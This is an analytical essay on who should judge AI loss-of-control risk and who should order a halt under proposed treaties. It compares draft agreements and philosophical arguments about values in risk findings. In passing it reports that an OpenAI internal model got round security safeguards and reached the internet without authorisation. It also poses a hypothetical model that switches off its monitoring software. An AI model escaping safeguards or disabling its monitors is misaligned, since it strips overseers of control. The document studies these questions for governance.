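# Separating scientific assessment from the political decision to activate an AI halt

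## The decision to halt frontier AI development and the steps inside it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them by training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and can do many other tasks. Some researchers have long warned that this work could end in a loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. By late 2026, the heads of some of the companies and the British prime minister were giving the same warning. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

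One proposed answer is a halt, in which a public authority orders a stop to the training or further development of AI systems above some level. A halt could begin at once or, under a conditional treaty such as the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, only once the risk meets a condition that the members have written down beforehand. A conditional treaty is easier to sign for a government that doubts the danger, since the government gives up little unless its doubt turns out to be wrong. But someone has to judge when the condition is met and someone has to stop the training, and a treaty can give these jobs to the same people or to different people.

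### Five steps

Between the first worrying test result and an idle data centre lie five steps.

1. Gathering evidence, from tests of AI systems, reports of incidents and inspection of how developers work.
2. Estimating the risk: judging from that evidence how likely a loss of control is, and how sure one can be of the estimate.
3. Setting the threshold, which is the level of risk at which a halt is due.
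4. Activating the halt, by whatever act puts it into force.
5. Enforcing it, by checking that developers have stopped and acting against those who have not.

The assessment consists of gathering evidence and estimating the risk. The finding is the experts' formal statement of what the assessment shows, including whether the risk has crossed the threshold.

Suppose forty countries have signed a conditional treaty. Their laboratories test a new model and find that in some trials it switches off the software monitoring it. A scientific panel weighs these results with others and estimates a 3 per cent chance of a loss of control within the next two years. The treaty, which parliaments ratified years earlier, sets the threshold for a halt at 1 per cent. A council of ministers votes for a halt, and an inspectorate with access to the large data centres confirms that the training runs have ended.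 The numbers are imaginary, but a treaty could divide the work among five bodies in this way, or give all five jobs to one body.

The laboratories in the example correspond to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Their official names vary. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, dates from 2023. Its American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

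In one British case, such an institute assessed the risk and the prime minister chose the response. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a warning, which the institute published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee: the institute believes, while "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This is an estimate of a kind, but the quoted sentence gives no probability, and there was no agreed threshold to compare it with. Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee, with himself as chair, and starting a diplomatic push through the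 G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The institute also published the letter at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Who holds activation

Under an advisory design, experts make the finding and governments decide whether to activate the halt. In the example of the forty countries, the ministers could read that the risk is three times the agreed level and still vote to wait for better data. Under a delegated design, the experts' finding activates the halt and governments must carry it out. The panel's finding of 3 per cent would end the training runs without a vote. A mixed design divides activation between experts and governments. For instance, the halt might start with the finding and lapse if two thirds of the ministers voted against it within sixty days.

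The three designs differ only in how a halt is activated. Governments may well write the threshold under a delegated design, and they would normally have to enforce the halt because they have the police and the courts. Experts may inspect data centres even under an advisory design. An arrangement can therefore have a standing scientific panel and a numerical threshold and still be advisory, because a minister has to sign before anything stops.

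### The pauses of 2026

As of December 2026, no conditional treaty is in force. Apart from a US order in June against two Anthropic models, the year's best-documented stops were ones AI companies imposed on themselves.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, describes the pause and says it came at "a real competitive cost". According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model prompted the pause by getting round security safeguards and reaching the internet without authorisation.

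On the same day in November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. The stop was partial, since smaller internal research continued, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes. The company will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its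 progress on security by January.

Neither pause was a halt, because no public authority ordered it, but both contained the same five steps, all inside one company. Anthropic examined its own models and security, set a standard for the next generation that it did not yet meet, postponed the run, and will itself judge in January whether the run may start. This has advantages, since nobody outside knows the systems as well and the company could act without first persuading a parliament or a rival. But the people who estimate the risk work for the firm that pays for the stop, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No outsider could have prolonged either pause. In its essay, OpenAI also complains that it has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

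Some of the evidence-gathering has begun to move outside the companies. Both promised this autumn to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has started working with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the access granted so far falls short of it. Even full access would not give evaluators the power to order a halt.

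### Company proposals for shared rules

Both companies now want rules that would also cover their competitors, but they differ over who should apply them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* treats this as the central disagreement between their two essays.

OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques improve, and a series of capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards suffice. The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls the question of how far AI should exceed people one "that society must answer", but the mechanism it proposes consists of standards that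 developers share. Diario TI points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit lies, who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, since they come from the company's internal code.

Amodei wants a law under which government agencies, or third parties licensed by the government, would test frontier models, and a public authority could block a model's training or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that a developer would have to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and that the responsible agency could extend the wait at its own discretion. The tester could be separate from the authority that orders a block, but the order would come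 from the state. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and who would decide whether they are good enough, which the proposal leaves vague.

The power Amodei describes applies to one model at a time. He rejects a general stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, which leaves the company to both make that assessment and act on it.

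In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of "pacing" AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. The request, as quoted in the paper, is for technical and governance tools, and it does not specify who would control them.

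### Talks between governments

In September, the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both sides' statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*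 (2026) claims a broader agreement on AI safety, but the remarks Rediff quotes from Bessent and China's state news agency do not mention one.

Incident alerts and shared testing methods would help with gathering evidence, but they give neither government a say over whether the other's companies may go on training, and they give no third body that power either. Trump was blunt about the prospect of such a body at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Taken literally, that means one elected person decides whether to activate a halt, with or without a scientific finding.

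Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that receives a bad report from its auditor chooses what to do about it.

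Britain has the most ambitious plan for an international text. It takes over the G20 presidency this month and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027, which the government is prioritising over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under the plan, independent experts could check whether developers are managing their risks, and the AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards. The compact does not currently include a halt. Burnham's office insists that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", which suggests that if a halt were ever added, experts would advise and governments would decide. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the plan as a non-binding proposal that does not aim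 to stop development, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that it needs the support of both Washington and Beijing.

A conditional treaty would have to settle how the halt is activated, which all these texts leave open. If governments keep that decision, they can weigh a halt against their other responsibilities, but they can also fail to act on a finding they dislike. If a finding starts the halt automatically, ministers cannot block it, but voters cannot remove the experts who wrote it, and those experts may write differently once they know their findings will trigger a halt. What, then, do the parties to such a treaty gain and lose by giving assessment and activation to different bodies?

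## Who makes the finding and who gives the order in draft AI treaties

Researchers and nonprofits, rather than diplomats, wrote the existing draft treaties for halting AI training, but several are detailed enough to show who would set the threshold, make the finding, activate the halt and enforce it.

Most draft treaties refer to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10²⁴ of them. Some drafts use a compute threshold only to identify models that deserve scrutiny. Others ban any training above the threshold, whatever the resulting model is like.

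### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Its members, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to a loss of control. The AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide how close is too close. The Observatory argued that the institutes know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private developers. They are not independent of governments, however, and a minister who wants to avoid a halt may also appoint the institute's director.

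*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. The institutes would set the training compute threshold above which a model comes under oversight, and would revise it as the technology changes. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. The tests would cover loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The states would also be ultimately responsible for enforcement.

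This is a delegated design with state enforcement. The institutes decide which models to examine, judge what counts as unacceptable and make the finding, and ministers never vote on whether to act on it. Whether the judgement of what is unacceptable can be scientific is a separate difficulty. The paper's abstract goes slightly further than its recommendations by giving the institutes themselves the authority to pause development. The difference would matter if a government was slow to act on a finding. Under the recommendations, the developer could keep training while its government was in breach of the treaty, whereas if the institutes could issue the order directly, a developer that kept training would be in breach too.

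The proposed halt also became narrower between 2024 and 2025. The Observatory's original proposal describes a general halt to potentially unsafe training, which would begin once AI as a whole came too close to the danger. In the 2025 version, the institutes pause one model at a time, so a rival's model of similar strength could continue until it received its own finding.

The largest gap is in how to resolve disagreement among the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues describe an international network in which an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. If the American institute cleared an American model and the British institute, reading the same results, considered the risk unacceptable, the provisions do not settle whether one adverse finding is enough, whether a majority must agree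 or whether the home institute prevails. Any member could stop a competitor's model if one adverse finding were enough. If the home institute prevailed, each government would employ the only people who could stop its own companies. The network's membership was also uncertain when the paper appeared, because China had no official national institute and five Chinese institutions shared the equivalent functions.

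The provisions are also ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which puts the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause arises only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. Many models could meet neither standard. The British institute has stated that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a careful tester might never be convinced that a model is safe or have proof that it is dangerous.

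The paper also gives no number for unacceptable risk, although the institutes may ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a quantified level. In 2024 the Observatory had suggested a 0.002 per cent chance of a loss of control per year, which it called the level people accept for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a US nuclear regulator's goal for damage to a reactor's core that equals 0.01 per cent a year, five times the Observatory's figure. Their provisions do not specify who could end a pause, whether a developer could appeal or what would happen to a state that ignored a finding.

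### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants large-scale training to stop without waiting for a finding. In November 2025 its governance team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of how such an agreement could look. The draft defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and it contains two kinds of stop.

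One rule bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as the agreement enters into force, without requiring an assessment of the particular model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers had already exceeded the limit by 2025, and frontier training would end on the first day. The limit for further training of existing models is stricter, at 10²³ FLOP.

The other stop applies to medium-sized runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. By the draft's estimates, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the bottom of this range and two years to reach the top. A government must report such a run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert organ, and give its staff access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. If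 monitoring later reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

The Executive Council sits above the technical body and initially has two members, the United States and China. Article III lets the council set policy and the budget, approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites, and appoint and recall the technical body's director-general. The council can take active decisions only by consensus, but any single member can veto a decision of the technical body.

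Experts can therefore order a pause, but either of two governments can cancel it. The article sets no deadline for a veto and does not require the government to give reasons. If the technical body paused a run in China, Beijing could veto the order even if Washington supported it. American inspectors, however, could have kept that run from starting by withholding their signature. Each government can thus prevent the other's medium-sized runs from starting but cannot be sure of stopping one that is under way.

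The director-general may change the compute limits at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A pause order, by contrast, stays in force if the two governments do nothing. The emergency power to change the limits probably matters more than the power to order a pause, since the ban already covers the largest runs, apart from exceptions the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine. Scher and colleagues write that models at the bottom of the monitored range have so far appeared harmless. They want the technical body to test medium-sized models mainly to learn whether the limits are still low enough.

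Enforcement begins with the member states, which must prohibit illegal runs on their own territory and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities. The council rules on violations and can demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus, and the articles do not exclude an accused member from the decision, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself.

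Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews the action, but the member need not wait for its permission or for a finding by the technical body. A single government can therefore decide from its own intelligence that someone is about to create superintelligence, and act on that judgement.

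### The treaty text published with the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to MIRI's agreement that has the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but a different political structure.

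*Article III* of the book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an Executive Council of fifteen and a Technical Secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit on the Executive Council, and the conference elects the other ten members. Most decisions take a simple majority, so no single government has a veto. As in MIRI's agreement, emergency changes to the limits lapse after thirty days unless they are extended. Eight of the fifteen governments on the council could vote to keep them in force, whereas MIRI's agreement requires the consent of both the United States and China.

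Under *Article IV* of the same draft, the agency can pause a training run or a class of runs on the grounds used in MIRI's agreement. The article gives this power to the agency as a whole and does not name the organ that would sign the order. If the Technical Secretariat signs, experts activate the stop, and the Executive Council, which oversees them, could presumably overrule them by majority. If the Executive Council has to vote first, the experts only advise. Leaving this open would invite a dispute during an emergency over which organ has the authority to order the stop.

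The rules for starting a medium-sized run are more permissive than MIRI's. If the agency has not replied within thirty days, the run counts as approved, though the agency may repeatedly extend the deadline by giving notice. A member can appeal excessive delay to the director or the Executive Council.

For violations, the Executive Council can recommend remedies, including sanctions. According to the notes to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, it may take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council's five permanent members have a veto, so a binding UN response would again depend on the consent of the main AI powers.

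### Other drafts

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. States would ban larger runs from the outset, regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over adjusting the limits and could lift the ban if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. Governments would thus impose the halt, but an expert agency could end it. Since the agency would also do research on highly powerful AI, it would partly be judging its own work. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI regardless of compute, and each state would have to decide for itself which systems the clause covers.

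The review by Scholefield and colleagues covers three further proposals. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency and makes developers' permission to continue depend on test results. Its criteria for which models to cover combine 10²⁵ FLOP with model size and expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this last criterion may be hard to enforce.

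Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. They set its limits by risk instead of compute. Only an international laboratory could develop a system above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed. Someone would have to assign systems to these levels, but governments could sign the convention long before they agreed on who would do it. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty does not exempt an international laboratory, so a jointly built model could receive an adverse finding like any other.

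The table compares the drafts whose institutions are described in most detail above. MIRI's agreement has two rows because its ban and its pause order work differently.

| Draft | Who sets the threshold or limit | Who makes the finding | Who activates the stop | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025 version) | AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes | The institutes' finding, which states must carry out | Member states |
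| MIRI agreement: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty; the technical body can propose changes, subject to veto | No risk finding needed | Entry into force | Member states; the council can call for sanctions |
| MIRI agreement: pause order | The technical body, case by case | The technical body | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes | Member states; the council can call for sanctions |
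| Book's draft: pause order | The agency, case by case | The agency | The agency, through an unnamed organ | Member states; the council can recommend sanctions |
| Miotti's compute cap | The treaty; later an agency | None to begin the ban; an agency to lift it | Entry into force | Member states; later also an agency |

### A limit fixed in advance or a fresh finding

With a compute limit, governments make the political choice once, when they sign the treaty. Inspectors then have to establish how many operations a training run used. That is a question of fact, so ministers have little to argue about. Compute is also fairly easy to police because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

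But the compute threshold is not based on a measurement of risk. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would begin regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low limit.

A fixed limit also grows weaker with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Over four years the factor is 81 (3⁴), so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then yield a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Single inventions can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improved efficiency by a factor of about seven by itself.

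Someone therefore has to keep lowering the limit, and must judge what models of a given size can do to decide how far to lower it. Miotti gives this work to an annual conference of states, at least until the agency exists. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute rules, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months, which diplomats could hardly manage. Scher and colleagues try to keep the limit effective for longer by banning research that would make training more efficient. That ban also needs expert judgement, since somebody has to define which research is dangerous and maintain the list of permitted training techniques.

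The fixed choice can be moved even further from the assessment of models. A proposal from October 2026 would build the pause into chip production, so that the pause needs no continuing finding about risk. MIRI's agreement already has its technical body coordinate the monitoring of new chips from the factory to installation in a declared facility. MIRI also mentions that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Either government could then permanently shut down the other's machines without a finding from anyone.

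The case for a conditional treaty is that a sceptical government would bear these burdens only if the evidence changed. The Observatory argued in 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level at which people could lose control of it, so the world could keep most of its benefits. It added that many politicians would find an immediate global pause unpalatable. MIRI acknowledges that its draft forgoes useful AI capabilities, gives up the American lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets.

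Scher and colleagues reply that the evidence may not arrive in time. No reliable method exists for predicting when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, and a halt has to come before the dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training. While governments waited for evidence, chips would also spread and become harder to track. This is a serious objection to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which depends on the tests the institutes run. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call such testing an immature science and note that rewording a test question can significantly alter the result. One remedy they discuss, from the researcher Luca Righetti, is to design tests whose results would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to build a biological weapon. A comparably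 persuasive test for loss of control is harder to imagine, because getting a clear positive result might mean actually losing control of the AI.

Doubt about the risk also has different consequences under the two approaches. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, training continues until the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so a developer can keep training if the institutes disagree or a test is ambiguous. Under a fixed limit, training has already stopped, and resuming it requires a judgement about risk. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their ban, such as a research field with years of demonstrated success in alignment and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Relaxing the ban would still need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt alone, however reassuring the technical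 body's evidence.

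## Whether a risk finding can be kept apart from a political choice

Every draft treaty needs somebody to judge the risk, either to begin a halt or to end one. Leaving that judgement to experts and the decision to activate a halt to governments assumes that the size of a risk is a matter of fact and the right response to it is a matter of values. Philosophers of science have disputed this assumption for more than seventy years, mostly with drugs and toxic chemicals in mind. If experts cannot estimate a risk without deciding how much a mistake would matter, a panel that is supposed only to inform ministers also makes part of their decision.

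### The Red Book

The classic statement of the division between risk findings and political choices comes from US chemical regulation. Critics had attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances, and Congress wanted more reliable and objective science behind such decisions. It provided for a study, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators often call the Red Book.

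The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* describes the framework as having three parts: research, risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessors establish whether a substance can cause a disease (hazard identification), how the effect grows with the dose (dose-response assessment), how much of the substance people encounter (exposure assessment) and, from these, how much harm to expect (risk characterisation). Risk management is deciding what to do, which also involves costs, laws and politics. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already recommended analysing the health data on pesticides independently of the economic impact, and according to its own history of the subject, it still follows the Red Book's principles.

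One practical reason to separate risk findings from political choices is that an official who wants to ban a chemical, and who also writes the risk estimate, may let the estimate shift in favour of the ban. Outsiders could not then tell how much of the estimate rests on evidence. Gregor Betz (2013) gives a democratic reason in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that political decisions rely on scientific findings, so if moral or political values shape those findings, a few experts end up setting goals that elected institutions should set.

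The Red Book supports separate institutions less strongly than its reputation suggests. According to the letter that accompanied it, the committee recommended no radical changes in how agencies organise their risk assessments. The committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. A treaty could therefore keep its scientific panel strictly separate from its council of ministers and still get poor findings if the panel has too little data.

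### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) makes the best-known argument that the division fails ("qua" means "in the role of"). Others had pointed out that scientists choose their topics according to their values and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought this far too weak, because scientists choose a topic before the research begins, and good scientists try to keep prejudice out of their research. His argument uses four premises to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgements.

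1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand more evidence about the drug. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. At 5 per cent, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and the data do not determine whether the level should be 5 per cent or 1.

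Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one. A panel that has to declare a training run safe would face much the same question about how high a probability of safety to demand.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) grants that accepting a hypothesis requires values, and concludes that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He imagines a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. That result might justify a veterinarian in inoculating pet monkeys but not a physician in inoculating children. If the laboratory declares the batch safe, it applies the veterinarian's standard to the children, and if it applies the physician's standard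 to everybody, it withholds a vaccine that is good enough for the monkeys. It can avoid this conflict by reporting the probability that the batch is free of virus and letting the veterinarian and the physician each decide.

Jeffrey's proposal fits the advisory design well. Like the physician and the veterinarian, treaty members would use the same finding but have different things at stake.

### One estimate and two decisions

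Jeffrey assumed that a rational person compares the expected value of each action, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The same rule gives a threshold for a halt.

Let C be the loss from a halt, including from delayed medicines and economic growth. Let L be the loss if people lose control of AI, measured in the same units, and p the probability that this happens without a halt. Assume for simplicity that a halt removes the risk entirely. A government that halts loses C for certain, while one that continues faces an expected loss of p × L. The halt is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

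Suppose two governments agree that C is 1 but disagree about L. The table shows their thresholds and the expected loss from continuing at three levels of risk.

| | L | Threshold (C/L) | Expected loss at 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 50 | 2% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Government B | 20 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If a panel reports a risk of 3 per cent, Government A should halt, because it expects to lose 1.5 by continuing and only 1 by halting. Government B expects to lose 0.6 by continuing, so it should continue. Neither has misread the science. A may expect the larger loss because, for example, it gives more weight to people not yet born, and no laboratory result could show that B must do the same.

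A treaty with a single threshold therefore settles a disagreement about values for all its members. By this rule, a threshold of 2 per cent implies that a loss of control is fifty times as bad as a halt. The Existential Risk Observatory's 0.002 per cent a year would imply that it is 50,000 times as bad as a year-long halt. A government might accept one of these ratios and find the other absurd. By voting on the threshold, it would also be voting on the ratio, even if the treaty mentioned only a probability.

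A's threshold also depends on the simplifying assumption that a halt would remove the risk entirely. If a halt would only halve the risk, perhaps because some developers would continue in secret, its benefit is halved and A's threshold doubles to 4 per cent. A should then continue if the risk is 3 per cent. How well a halt would work is largely a factual question, so a panel that estimates only the danger of continuing leaves out information the ministers need.

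### Choices inside the estimate

The division holds so far, because the panel supplies p and the governments supply C and L. But Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. A scientist who reports that the probability is 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for this number was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties, that Rudner's objection was among the most serious, and that they might be fatal to it.

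Rudner's objection applies again to every further attempt to avoid it, and Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* shows that it has practical consequences. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

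An expert who is unsure whether a tissue slide shows cancer still has to classify it. Calling too many doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak rules, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s helped to weaken water standards in Maine. Classifying the doubtful slides involved a value judgement before anyone calculated a risk, even though a minister would have taken the results for raw data.

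Experts could record their doubt about each slide and carry it through to the final result, but Douglas objects that they often cannot measure that doubt. Studies of rare cancers, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some diseases, but nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong. An estimate of the error rate may also be wrong, so somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Outsiders are less likely to notice this value judgement than one about the slides themselves.

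People who test AI systems have to make similar judgments. If a model switches off the software monitoring it, a tester reading the log must decide whether the model was evading oversight or had clumsily removed a program that slowed down its task. That decision changes the count of dangerous incidents, and the panel's estimate depends on that count.

Suppose the panel reports a range of 1 to 5 per cent instead of a single figure. Government B can carry on, because its break-even point is 5 per cent, the top of the range. Government A's threshold of 2 per cent lies inside the range, so it should continue if the true figure is below 2 per cent and halt if it is higher. A's decision will therefore depend on how the panel summarises its uncertainty.

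Suppose the range comes from two models of how a loss of control might happen, one giving 1 per cent and the other 5. If the panel gives them equal weight, the average is 3 per cent and A halts. If it gives the lower estimate more than three quarters of the weight, the average falls below 2 per cent and A continues. The method of averaging can also affect the decision. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is about 2.2 per cent. A government with L at 40, and so a threshold of 2.5 per cent, would halt on the ordinary average and continue on the geometric one. The panel also decides how wide the range should be and whether to include an unlikely third model.

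Douglas thinks that experts should consider the consequences of error when they make such choices, as everyone else must. A driver or a doctor who ignored them would be negligent. But under a treaty, experts and ministers would count the same harm twice if the experts leaned towards the higher model because a loss of control would be terrible, and the ministers then multiplied the result by a large L. Experts who worry more about the harm from a needless halt could make the opposite error, and ministers could not correct either error without knowing what the experts had done.

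### Reporting only what is certain

Betz thinks the critics have given scientists too few options. Their argument works if an adviser must choose between plain statements, such as "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin does not cause cancer", but an adviser can make a weaker claim. The panel in the example could report each model's result separately, show how the answer changes with the weights, or say only that it cannot rule out a risk of 5 per cent. Betz holds that a scientist can always weaken a statement until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". The remaining chance of error is then too small to matter for any decision, so Rudner's regress stops.

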